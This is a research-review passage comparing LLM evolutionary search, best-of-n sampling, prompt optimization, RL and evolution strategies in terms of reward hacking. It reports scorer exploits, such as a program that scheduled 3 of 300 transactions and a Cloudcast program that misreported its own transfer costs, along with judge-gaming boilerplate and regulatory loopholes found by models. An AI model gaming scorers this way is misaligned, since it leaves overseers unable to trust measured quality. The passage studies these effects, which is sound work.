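In their second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared evolution with independent sampling by the number of tokens each used. For the independent samples, they drew 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. Generating a program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling, because the evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive. Earlier comparisons had usually allowed both methods the same number of programs,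 which gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, after the researchers removed programs that exploited the scorers. The ranges cover the three systems. The last column shows how much the sampling score rose when the number of samples last doubled.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Gain from last doubling |
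|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| PRISM (server scheduling) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

At equal cost, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that a long series of improvements is useful on this task.

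Even a small lead in score can take many more samples to match. If each further doubling of the sample added the same percentage as the last one, sampling would need less than three times as many programs to close a 5% gap on Cloudcast, but about 500 times as many to close a 4% gap on transaction scheduling. Closing the smallest gap on the Heilbronn problem would take more than 30,000 times as many. These estimates are probably too low, since gains from doubling usually shrink.

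Evolution can therefore go far beyond any practical best-of-n, though on some tasks this adds little. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, because it ends when the pool of samples runs out. At that point, evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded runs and was still improving.

The size of evolution's lead depends on the language model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the leads were again large on the Heilbronn problem and small on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's lead on Cloudcast rose to between 53% and 59%. All three models are small and date from 2025, and stronger ones could widen or narrow the lead.

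### Finding an exploit and spreading it

On transaction scheduling, the best score from AdaEvolve, an evolutionary method, was initially 5.06 times that of independent sampling. Its program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which made the schedule very short, and the scorer didn't check that all of them were included. Requiring complete schedules reduced the ratio to 1.02.

The best score among the 8,000 independent samples was lower, so none of them can have fully used this exploit. That could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that evolution is better at discovering exploits. Only three of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with a program that left out transactions, or one run per 8,000 programs written. If independent samples contained such programs at that rate, a pool of 8,000 would have none 37% of the time.

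Evolutionary search differed more clearly from independent sampling after an exploit had been found. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. Independent sampling might also return an exploit as its best program, but finding one doesn't make the next sample more likely to contain it.

Repeating an evolutionary run and keeping the best result is a form of best-of-n, with runs in place of outputs. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs on this task produced the extreme exploit. At that rate, a single run would have a 5% chance of producing it, and keeping the best of three runs would have about a 15% chance of selecting it. Keeping the best of all 40 was certain to select it.

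The exploit also inflated AdaEvolve's average score. Oved and colleagues ranked AdaEvolve first for a single run on this task, with an average of 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

Other scorers had similar gaps. One Cloudcast exploit misreported the price of its own transfers but still passed the check that all the data had arrived. On PRISM, the raw scorer accepted servers that answered as few as 2% of requests, so the best programs in 22 of 120 runs failed a direct check. The circle-packing and Heilbronn scorers check the finished construction directly, and the researchers found no exploits of either.

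### Evolving prompts

The same kind of search can evolve a model's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a case of prompt optimization in which boilerplate raised the judged pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at finding defects didn't change. If precision measures true quality, the entire 56.9-point gain was proxy error.

Prompt search scores a prompt by the average score of its outputs, so it reweights prompts rather than individual outputs. An instruction can therefore change outputs in ways unrelated to their scores. One edit to the prompt can make a phrase that the model almost never used appear in nearly every answer. Best-of-n could not do this, because it can make an output at most n times as likely.

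Best-of-n could have reached a similar pass rate without the boilerplate, because it would have selected from explanations that the original prompt already produced. If every case had the same 23.1% chance of passing, the best of six explanations would pass 79% of the time. The reported figures don't show how well the judge's verdict tracked precision among those explanations, so it is unclear whether precision would have improved.

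A bad edit also has lasting effects. Wahi points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer it applies to, rather than just one user as a single misleading answer would. But people can read a prompt, compare versions and undo a change, which is much harder with model weights. Limiting the length of edits gives less protection than it seems to, because one short line can change behaviour a great deal.

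Small test sets also cause error. In the same project, tuning a judge's prompt on 15 code directories brought its agreement with the reference labels to 80%, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Wahi's remedy combines held-out cases with mechanical checks that can reject an edit even if a language-model reviewer approves it. These observations come from a production system, not a controlled comparison of methods.

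### Prompt evolution against reinforcement learning

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems and rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model for plans that scored well under the rules. Thirty-two of the systems came from real regulations with later amendments removed, so each removed amendment corresponded to a known loophole. Another 20 used invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented regulations into fictional worlds.

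The researchers gave the same number of attempts to reinforcement learning, best-of-n and EvoPrompt, an evolutionary method in which a language model combines and mutates candidates. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
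| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

The paper's results don't support a general ranking of the methods. Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, the result the paper emphasizes. But evolution did equally well on invented regulations, and both evolution and best-of-n found more loopholes in the fictional worlds.

On real regulations, a language-model judge rated EvoPrompt's loophole strategies as less feasible than those from reinforcement learning (1.9 versus 2.8 out of 4) but more severe. Liu and colleagues think the severity came from implausible, made-up details.

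The best-of-n comparison is somewhat uneven. After each round of reinforcement learning, the simulator closed the loopholes already found, which pushed the model towards new ones. Best-of-n made all its attempts at once, without that feedback. Matching the number of attempts also leaves out the compute used to update the model's weights. The study counts loopholes found, so it can't show which method would give higher true quality at the same proxy score.

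### Evolution strategies on model weights

Evolution strategies apply random variation to a model's weights, θ. In each round, the program makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise, σε, to the weights of each. Every entry of ε is an independent standard normal draw, and σ sets the size of the noise. The program then measures each copy's average proxy score on a set of prompts and updates the original model:

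θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ zᵢ·εᵢ,

where α is the step size and zᵢ is copy i's score after subtracting the mean of all N scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The model moves towards noise that raised the score and away from noise that lowered it. The program then discards the copies. It never has to compute a gradient through the network.

In effect, the method still follows a gradient. If Ū(θ) is the average proxy score of a model with weights θ, then

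E[Ū(θ + σε)·ε]/σ = ∇E[Ū(θ + σε)].

The right-hand side is the gradient of the score averaged over nearby weights. Since U = V + X, this gradient is the sum of a quality gradient and an error gradient, as in policy-gradient training. With very small noise, evolution strategies and policy-gradient training have the same expected update direction before any rescaling or KL penalty. Like prompt evolution, evolution strategies score a whole model at a time, so they don't reweight individual outputs by score.

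Larger noise can weaken the effect of narrow exploits on the search. Suppose the score gain from an exploit follows a bell curve of width s around some point in weight space. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the peak's height by √(s²/(s² + σ²)) for each direction in which the exploit is sensitive. With ten such directions, if s is a third of σ, only 0.001% of the height remains and the exploit hardly affects the search. If s is three times σ, 59% remains.

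Evolution strategies should therefore tend to miss exploits that depend on precise weights but still find robust ones, such as a general habit of padding answers, which could easily survive small changes to the weights. The averaging also hides good solutions that depend on precise weights, so it doesn't inherently favour quality over proxy error.

Qiu and colleagues claimed in September 2025 that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models with billions of weights using only 30 noisy copies per round. Their evidence on hacking came from a task that rewarded a model only for matching the length of short reference answers. With a weak KL penalty or none, some GRPO runs learned to produce short nonsense. The evolution strategies runs did not, even without a KL penalty.

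That result fits the averaging argument if the nonsense depended on fairly precise weights, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. It also used only one reward, which had an obvious flaw. A broader test would use both methods to train models against the same learned reward model, then compare true quality at equal proxy scores. It would also cover robust flaws, such as a preference for long answers.
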